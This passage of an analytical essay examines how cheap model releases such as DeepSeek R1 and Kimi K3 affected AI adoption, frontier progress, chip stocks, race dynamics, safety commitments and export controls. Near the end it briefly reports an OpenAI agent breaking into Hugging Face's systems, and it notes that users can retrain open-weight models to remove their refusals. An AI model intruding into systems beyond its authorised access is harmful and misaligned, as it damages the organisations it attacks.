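Adoption rose fastest after K3, but the 12-week gain had already increased by 0.8 points in the spring, before K3 existed, and it increased by slightly less in the summer. With about 20,000 replies to each survey, sampling error alone could shift the measured gain by around half a point. Even exact figures could not isolate K3's effect, because several better models and OpenAI's price cuts also arrived that summer.

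Much of the later growth came from very small firms. Up to early May, the share of firms using AI had grown only among those with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, 23 per cent of firms with one to four employees used AI, up from less than 20 per cent in the spring. These small firms were probably not responding to API prices, because most were using free tools or cheap subscriptions if they resemble the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey.

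Changes in the wording of the Census Bureau's survey have caused larger jumps in reported AI use than any model release. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the reported share almost doubled. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes another change in October 2026, made because a presidential order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next survey, the share of firms answering that they did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, although *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (International Business Times UK) notes that nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. The comparable figures after K3 therefore cover only 12 weeks, which is too short to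 show the effect of products that companies build on a cheap model.

The survey would also miss some large changes. It counts every firm equally, and firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 per cent of firms, though they employ 56 per cent of workers. About 40 per cent of these firms already use AI. If all the others started, the national figure would rise by only about half a percentage point. A separate survey of executives, which weights firms by their number of employees, found that 78 per cent of workers were at firms using AI in November 2025, when the Census figure was about 18 per cent.

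A yes-or-no question also cannot measure how much AI a firm uses. A company that replaces one chatbot with a thousand agents still answers yes, as does one that switches from OpenAI to Moonshot. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 per cent of firms with AI used it in no more than three business functions, so their use could grow a lot without changing the headline figure. Only about 10 per cent of the firms they contacted replied, and those that did may not be typical.

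### Where DeepSeek found its users

DeepSeek's app displaced ChatGPT at the top of the US App Store in January 2025, but a year later it was outside the top 500, according to *DeepSought* (Siegler, 2026).

Chinese organisations adopted R1 on a much larger scale. In February 2025, Tencent and Baidu added it to their search services although both had their own models, and Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek to handle government paperwork. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that companies which had relied on closed models began putting R1 into their products, helped by its MIT licence.

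Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, and Cloud Wars puts its share at 11 to 20 per cent across large parts of the continent. It had few users in North America and Europe. The figure for China is probably too high. Microsoft estimates AI use from data collected by its own products, which may miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The data company QuestMobile also counted more monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao than for DeepSeek in August 2025.

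DeepSeek's free chatbot needs no credit card, which helps in poorer countries, but price alone can't explain where it is popular, because ChatGPT also has a free version. DeepSeek did best where American services face restrictions, and in Africa Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it through partnerships with telecom operators. A large share of a market without American competitors is weak evidence of what customers would choose if they had both.

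DeepSeek's free chatbot did not help lower-income countries catch up in 2025. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 13.1 to 14.1 per cent in the Global South and from 22.9 to 24.7 per cent in the Global North. Both shares grew by just under 8 per cent, although Microsoft describes the North as growing almost twice as fast, which is true in percentage points. The largest gain was in South Korea, where hardly anyone used DeepSeek. Microsoft attributes it to government policy, better Korean-language models and the craze for ChatGPT's images.

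Western companies mostly stayed away from DeepSeek's models. McConnon and Nicoud's *DeepSeek goes global, AI goes local* quotes the IBM researcher Kaoutar El Maghraoui, who six months after R1's release called business adoption of DeepSeek "very limited" and blamed weak guarantees on privacy, security and legal compliance. IBM sells competing AI services, but Ramp's figures on open models also suggest limited adoption. Some Western developers did build on DeepSeek's work. In November 2025 the American start-up Deep Cogito released a model made by further training DeepSeek-V3, which Hugging Face called the leading US open-weight model.

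## Does a cheap release bring more capable AI sooner?

A cheap release probably brings more capable AI forward by a few months at most, and only if the leading developers learn something new from it. It could also delay more capable AI, if lower prices leave developers with less money for training. R1 caused no visible delay, since the largest buyers of AI chips planned to spend more than twice as much in 2026 as they had planned for 2025. R1 doesn't seem to have changed many forecasts either, partly because OpenAI's o1 and o3 had already shown what reasoning models could do.

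### What a published method can add

Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows *g*-fold a year, and someone publishes a method that makes training *k* times more efficient. After *t* years, developers have *kg*<sup>*t*</sup> times the original effective compute instead of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. The method therefore advances the frontier by ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years, the extra time developers would have needed to reach the same level without it.

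With *k* = 2 and *g* = 15, the advance is 0.26 years, or about three months. These inputs are illustrative, but 15 is close to current estimates. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Multiplying 5 by 3, a value within that range, gives 15. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives 8, and multiplying the high ends gives 36.

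The table uses three sizes of gain from Amodei's essay on DeepSeek. He wrote that every frontier company often finds gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x.

| Efficiency gain, *k* | Advance if *g* = 8 | Advance if *g* = 15 | Advance if *g* = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 month | 0.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 10 months | 8 months |

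Algorithms may be improving faster than this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with older ones of equal ability and found that the training computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there is so little data. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests an even higher rate, though one view in the discussion of it is that the method overestimates progress and that a factor of 3 is too low. If the true factor were 10, a doubling of efficiency would be worth only two months. But these estimates measure how quickly developers can match an existing model, which may be easier than improving on the best one.

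The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the leading companies knew none of the method and would not have found it themselves. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency, so those companies probably already knew much of what DeepSeek published. The growth rate *g* already includes discoveries of this kind. If OpenAI would have found a method on its own four months later, publication puts OpenAI ahead of where it would otherwise have been for only those four months, unless the early start leads to other discoveries.

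A gain measured in one training run may also be larger or smaller in a run of a different size. V3's final run used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while the largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 170 times as many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefit of better algorithms depends heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain for very small models could be only 20-fold. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing an older network design with the Transformer and from better balancing model size and training data. A release that only makes existing designs run more efficiently is unlikely to matter as much as either change.

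Published methods help followers more than leaders. Meta's Llama 3 405B used 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and an 11-fold efficiency gain equals almost eleven months of progress when *g* is 15. That could bring Meta much closer to the leaders without advancing the frontier.

### Spending the savings on larger models

A more efficient method advances the frontier only if developers don't cut their spending to match. Suppose a developer has planned a $1 billion training run when a method appears that doubles efficiency. If it trains the planned model for $500 million, the frontier advances no further than it would have anyway. If it spends the full $1 billion, it gets twice the effective compute, as the formula assumes. It might even spend $1.5 billion because the return is better, which would give it three times the effective compute and an advance of almost five months instead of three.

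Amodei argued that companies almost never keep the savings from efficiency gains. In his view, a more intelligent model is so valuable that the gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", and total spending also rises. He told ChinaTalk that several companies would soon produce models of R1's quality very cheaply while spending much more on stronger ones, and that DeepSeek would probably do the same.

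The record fits his account. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year over a period when algorithms were improving quickly, so developers clearly did not use the improvements to shrink their budgets. But this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending. Developers might have spent just as much anyway because investors were offering the money.

Developers also need chips to spend the money on. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Developers can make up the difference for a while by training for longer or using a larger share of their chips for training. If growth in training computation eventually slowed to 2.5-fold a year while algorithms still improved 3-fold, *g* would be 7.5. A doubling of efficiency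 would then be worth four months, because the frontier would advance more slowly by other means.

### How thinner margins could cancel the gain

Developers pay for training out of revenue and investors' money, and a cheap rival can reduce both. A commenter on *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a LessWrong post about the events of January 2025, therefore thought DeepSeek would probably delay advanced AI. The commenter compared DeepSeek to a drug company that copies another company's product. AI developers lack the patents that let drug companies recover the cost of research, and have little protection beyond the few months before open models catch up.

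The effect on the frontier depends on how much the growth of training computation slows. Suppose a release doubles efficiency at once but reduces this growth from 5-fold a year to a lower rate, *c*-fold. After *t* years, effective compute is 2(*c*/5)<sup>*t*</sup> times what it would have been without the release. This factor falls below 1 after ln(2)/ln(5/*c*) years. The table compares the frontier with its path without the release, where *g* is 15.

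| Growth of training computation after the release | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (no slowdown) | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 4-fold | 2 months ahead | 1 month ahead | Level |
| 2.5-fold | Level | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |

A fairly small loss of funding can therefore cancel the gain within three years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, so 5-fold annual growth in computation requires spending to grow about 3.4-fold, and 4-fold growth requires 2.7-fold. Spending could almost triple every year and still be too low to keep the frontier on its old path. The table also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but a shortage of money would probably slow that work too, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

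### Nvidia's shares and spending plans after R1

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that developers would need fewer expensive chips. Kahn (2025) argued in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that the Jevons effect could instead increase demand for chips. Amodei thought R1 was clearly not bad for Nvidia and called the fall "baffling".

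Spending plans support Kahn and Amodei. Three days before the fall, Meta said it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025, and a week after the fall, Google's parent company Alphabet announced a plan of about $75 billion. Világgazdaság's *Fekete október* (2026) reports plans for 2026 of $135–145 billion at Meta and $195–205 billion at Alphabet, about 2.2 and 2.7 times the 2025 figures. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal article reporting that American technology shares soon recovered after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars. Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion when its shares reached their record high on 6 October 2026, compared with about $3.5 trillion just before the fall.

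The largest buyers of chips would hardly have made plans like these if R1 had seriously discouraged investment. Spending might still have grown faster without R1, and much of it pays for serving customers rather than training new models.

The market reacted much less to Kimi K3. Nvidia fell 2.21 per cent on 17 July 2026, the date Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) gives for K3's unveiling. An index of chip makers' shares fell about 10 per cent that week but only 1.6 per cent on Friday the 17th, so most of the loss came earlier in the week. CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* also mentions the delay to Google's new Gemini model, investors taking profits after a steep rise, and heavy use of borrowed money to buy shares. The index was still up more than 60 per cent for the year.

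A cheap model threatens the margins of rival developers more directly than those of chip makers. According to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), the market analyst Tony Sycamore calculated that the estimated valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by $314 billion after K3. Meanwhile, shares in the Chinese chip maker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4 per cent, because investors expected competition between developers to increase spending on chips. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time, so the $314 billion is a rough guess. The fall also didn't stop Anthropic from raising $91 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

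### The sell-off of October and November 2026

A far larger fall in AI shares began after 6 October 2026. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that by 20 November Nvidia had lost 47.5 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 17.9 per cent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the market's swings partly to cheaper tokens. Open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed token prices down, while the cost of renting AI chips had gone up. Both changes reduce the margin of a developer that rents chips and sells tokens, so cheap models could leave less money for training.

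Higher chip rents are also evidence against the fear that hurt Nvidia in January 2025, which was that cheap models would make chips less necessary. If that had happened, rents should have fallen.

The timing suggests that cheaper tokens were not the main cause of the sell-off. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for tokens fell from March to early September, yet the Nasdaq reached its record high in October. Low prices could have affected shares only once companies published their results, but the results that worried investors most in late October came from Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Világgazdaság reports that Alphabet's revenue grew by 25 per cent and Meta's by 26 per cent. Alphabet still spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in that quarter, and Meta $2.1 billion more, because they were building so many data centres.

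Higher interest rates hurt companies that had borrowed to build data centres. On 14 October, American inflation figures were higher than expected. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and relies heavily on debt, fell by 15 per cent that day and another 8.5 per cent the next morning, according to UA.News' *Nasdaq falls 1.06% amid sell-off in AI company stocks*. Rising chip rents should have helped CoreWeave, so the cost of its debt explains the fall better than token prices do. In early November, voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500 index of large American companies then fell by 4.4 per cent, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

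Nvidia also lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who stepped down on 12 November after a scandal. The shares fell 14 per cent on 20 November, the day Reuters reported that American regulators were examining the company's accounts. By then Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value, according to Bomey. Three days later the board reinstated Huang, and the company gained nearly $1 trillion in one day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Token prices cannot explain a one-day recovery of that size, so uncertainty about Nvidia's leadership must account for a good part of its fall.

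Much of the recovery disappeared over the next two days. The United States put one of Nvidia's customers on a trade blacklist and proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, and new data showed inflation was still high. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI did not think the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises were the main cause of the trouble in AI shares, but he did not think the timing was a coincidence either. The export limits may also delay cheap releases. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) links to a report that American restrictions could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027 and stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

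Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Cheaper tokens probably made investors less confident of future profits at a time when borrowing was becoming expensive, but the other causes were enough to produce a large fall on their own. Cheap releases can explain only part of the effect of cheaper tokens, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also cutting prices to compete with each other.

By the end of November, the sell-off had not visibly reduced spending on AI. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the company had raised its forecast for 2027. Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan from $130 billion to $135 billion in the same results that showed its negative cash flow, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*. Alphabet planned to spend "significantly more" in 2027 than in 2026.

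These figures would be slow to show a cutback, however, because companies order chips long before they arrive, and Meta alone had signed more than $450 billion of leases that it could not cancel. Borrowing costs react faster. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 per cent. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle and Alphabet against default reached record levels. Világgazdaság cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI infrastructure will need about $1.5 trillion of outside money by 2028. If lenders hold back, training computation could grow more slowly from 2027, and the losses in the table above could occur.

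### Did forecasters expect advanced AI sooner after R1?

A timeline is a forecast of when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, which also appeared on the EA Forum on 28 January 2025, put the median dates on the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold at around 2030 and noted that they had not moved dramatically in recent months. The Metaculus median had been about 2040 until early 2023, then dropped to around 2033 before reaching 2030, so most of the change came well before R1. But the post appeared only eight days after R1's release, too soon to rule out a slower response.

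R1 also arrived so soon after OpenAI's reasoning models that a later change in forecasts would be hard to attribute to it. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December, one month before R1. The o3 model solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which surprised the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI. OpenAI's models had already shown that training in reasoning could advance the frontier, and R1 showed that another company could do much the same thing cheaply. Forecasters who had followed o3 closely had less to learn from R1 about the pace of progress, but those who first noticed reasoning models because of R1 might have changed their forecasts in response to OpenAI's earlier advance.

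*The Game Board has been Flipped* made the same distinction. Its argument for shorter timelines relied on o3 and on the opinions of well-known people in the field. Altman and Amodei expected AGI within three years, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected AI to be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs in six to eight years, at least five years sooner than she had forecast in 2023. The post discussed DeepSeek separately and drew conclusions mainly about who would have advanced AI. It revised its estimate of China's lag behind the United States from about two years to 3 to 12 months. It suggested that DeepSeek's methods might speed up progress but gave no new date on that basis.

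Amodei said that DeepSeek had not changed his forecast, since he had already allowed for falling costs. He still expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had pushed his median date for AGI back from 2027 to 2028 by the time the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, though R1 might suggest an earlier date. He said his main reason was the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, which a lower price does not close.

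## Does a cheap release make developers and governments take more risks?

A cheap release can push rivals to take more risks, mainly by narrowing the leader's advantage. But there is little evidence that any release has made a developer less careful. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous development in February 2026, it blamed its competitors' progress and did not mention their prices. Governments reacted more visibly. The release of R1 started an argument over whether chip export limits work, and the release of K3 led American officials to threaten sanctions.

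### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here *e* measures hostility, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

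Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The follower's payoff is then about *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). It holds back only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means that *s* can be no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

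*s* = Δ/*e*,

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the probability of disaster is 70 per cent. If the follower narrows the lead to 0.1, it rises to 90 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but hostility falls to 0.5, it drops to 40 per cent.

The table applies the model's formulas to random capabilities with µ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility, *e* | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know all |
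|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

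Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant.

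The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow developers down and only the winner's precautions matter. In the present market, companies release one AI model after another, and they can lose customers by releasing a careless product. The race model therefore fits a final race to very powerful AI better than it fits the competition between R1 and o1.

### What the model predicts for a cheap release

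In the theoretical model, a release that narrows the lead makes the leader less careful only if it comes from the closest rival. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the leading American companies are probably closer to one another than that. A cheap model from the company in fourth place should therefore not change how careful the first is. Between countries, however, America's closest rival is China, and R1 reduced America's apparent lead, so the theory predicts a larger effect on governments than on companies.

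*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, argues that a smaller lead can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the rivals are. If they are very hostile, a country slightly behind may risk using a technology it has not yet made safe, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, the country behind does not use the risky technology until it has caught up, so a narrower gap increases the danger.

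A cheap release also shows rivals how far its developer has got. In the table, moving from private to shared knowledge reduces the risk when hostility is moderate and makes no difference when it is at its maximum. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the assumption that the best score always wins with one in which luck also matters. It finds that shared knowledge is then safer on average, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. Shared knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. But R1 and K3 revealed that the gap was narrower than many people thought, and teams cut corners when they discover a narrow gap.

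Cheap rivals may also reduce the profit from winning. Suppose every team gains *B* from safe AI, whoever builds it, and the winner gains an extra prize Π. Hostility is then Π/(*B* + Π), so a smaller prize makes the race safer. If Π equals *B* and the lead is 0.3, the probability of disaster is 40 per cent. A release that cuts the lead to 0.1 raises the probability to 80 per cent, or to 70 per cent if it also halves the prize. The prize would have to fall by 80 per cent to bring the probability back to 40 per cent.

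The balance is different in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where laboratories choose how fast to develop AI. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total danger by more than

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, κ the value of a head start in winning the prize, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's example this threshold is 8.3 per cent for three laboratories and 10.6 per cent for four, so a new competitor speeds up the race. But if the fourth laboratory's arrival also halved the prize, the threshold would be 7.1 per cent, and all of them would slow down. These inputs are illustrative. Gan takes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe with three racing laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and does not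 present it as an estimate.

Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The releases of R1 and K3 fell far short of this condition because, although DeepSeek and Moonshot published a great deal, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their own methods private and could use whatever they learned to move faster.

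People do not always behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5, but unsafe choices raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The preregistered hypothesis was that players would choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they did not. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. If companies behave like this, a cheap release would mainly affect those it overtakes. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant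 in only some versions of the analysis.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of competition is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, it instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. If it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause. This resembles the rule *s* = Δ/*e*, under which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

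Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism also quotes him as saying that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. Neither remark is about cheap models, and the timing doesn't suggest that a cheap release led Anthropic to ease its restrictions, which it did 13 months after R1 and almost five months before K3. R1 may still have contributed indirectly by increasing the number of developers who would carry on if Anthropic paused.

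The change was also smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred an open change to a silent breach. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also thought it better for the company to be honest about what it would do, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team relaxes its precautions slightly in response to the others until all of them are taking large risks.

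Competition has not always won, as OpenAI's postponed open-weight model and its abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra show.

### Calls to slow down during a price war

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of more capable AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. A limit on development might shield those companies from cheap rivals if it stopped those rivals from catching up.

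Anthropic and OpenAI were cutting prices that same month. A company can sell existing abilities more cheaply while slowing its work on new ones, so the cuts were consistent with what their leaders had said. But a price war makes it harder for one company to slow down alone, because its customers already have reasons to leave.

Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies seeking only profit can restrain each other without government help if the danger is high enough, but that both race when it is low. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because one can build a large lead before its rival notices. A cheap release with open weights only partly reduces this problem, because it reveals a rival's published model but not the one the rival is still training.

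On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race. Requiring every laboratory to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would also shift computing power from customers to research. A common rule on speed would lower the risk to 6 per cent.

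### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States feared that it had fallen behind and founded NASA the following year. In January 2025 The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* argued that R1 was a comparable shock. Many people had believed that Americans invented new technologies and the Chinese only commercialised them, yet a Chinese model now matched the best American ones with far fewer chips.

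*DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejected the comparison with Sputnik, at least for now. The Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American technology and in near-total secrecy, whereas DeepSeek used American chips and published its model. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British think tank RUSI, added that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could use them with more computing power. It argued that China could produce a real shock by applying AI more widely across its economy or by succeeding with a different approach, such as brain-inspired AI.

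The critics were right that R1 did not put China ahead technologically, but the comparison can affect policy even if it is wrong. In the race model, if a government comes to see its rival's success as twice as bad, the leader's safety at any given lead is halved. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. After K3, a columnist cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* suggested that China's progress could be a "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthened their arguments against regulation. Strengthening those arguments is probably the most direct way for a cheap release to increase risk, though stronger lobbying arguments do not prove that a government changed its rules.

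### Did R1 show export controls failing?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Many commentators concluded from R1 that the policy had failed, because DeepSeek had come close to o1 with weaker chips. CSIS concluded that controls could not stop Chinese innovation but would limit its scale, since serving millions of users also takes a lot of computing power. RUSI replied that DeepSeek had obtained its H800 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2023, so the controls might not yet have had their full effect. DeepSeek's founder had said that access to chips was the company's biggest challenge.

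Lovely notes that Amodei also defended the export controls on chips. Amodei believed that DeepSeek's efficiency gains were on trend. If so, R1 showed what a skilled team could do with the chips it had, and the team could have done more with more chips.

Much of the disagreement was about what the controls were for. R1 is good evidence that the controls could not keep China from producing a near-frontier model, but much weaker evidence about whether they limit how many such models China can train. Open weights weaken the limit on serving users, because foreign companies can run a Chinese model on their own chips, as American hosts on OpenRouter do.

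A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand, and of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable (distillation). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*), and Moonshot denied using American models (Egypt Independent).

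If Kratsios was right about the chips, K3 shows that the controls were badly enforced and suggests that the banned chips were worth having. If he was wrong, K3 shows how much a Chinese company could do without them. The analyst Paul Triolo offers better evidence that the controls are losing their force. Fortune (2026) reports his observation that the Chinese company Meituan had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips, which he said would have been inconceivable in October 2022. But China might have developed such chips even without the controls.

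### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is before it publishes the weights. After that, it cannot correct, restrict or shut down the model for everyone, as it could with a closed model, because downloaded copies work without its servers. Changing the licence or deleting the original files does not affect those copies. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after publication, the developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

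American officials accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic and threatened sanctions before it released K3's weights, but Moonshot released them on schedule. Sanctions could still hurt the company or discourage later releases, but they could not remove K3 from computers around the world. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes the outlet's technology editor, who thinks countries should strengthen their own defences instead.

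Defenders of open weights argue that the benefits justify the loss of control. CSIS says that start-ups and researchers can inspect and improve such models without a large budget. Thorbecke reports in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* that 179 start-ups and founders signed a letter against a ban when Washington considered restricting Chinese models after K3. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed another letter defending open models, while Anthropic signed neither letter. Many supporters had commercial reasons, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and cloud companies earn money by hosting them.

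Thorbecke also argues that a national ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage without reducing the danger of cyberattacks, because everyone else could still use the models. Open models can also help defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 in its response. This single case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than they help attackers.

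## How often have capabilities jumped ahead of their trend?

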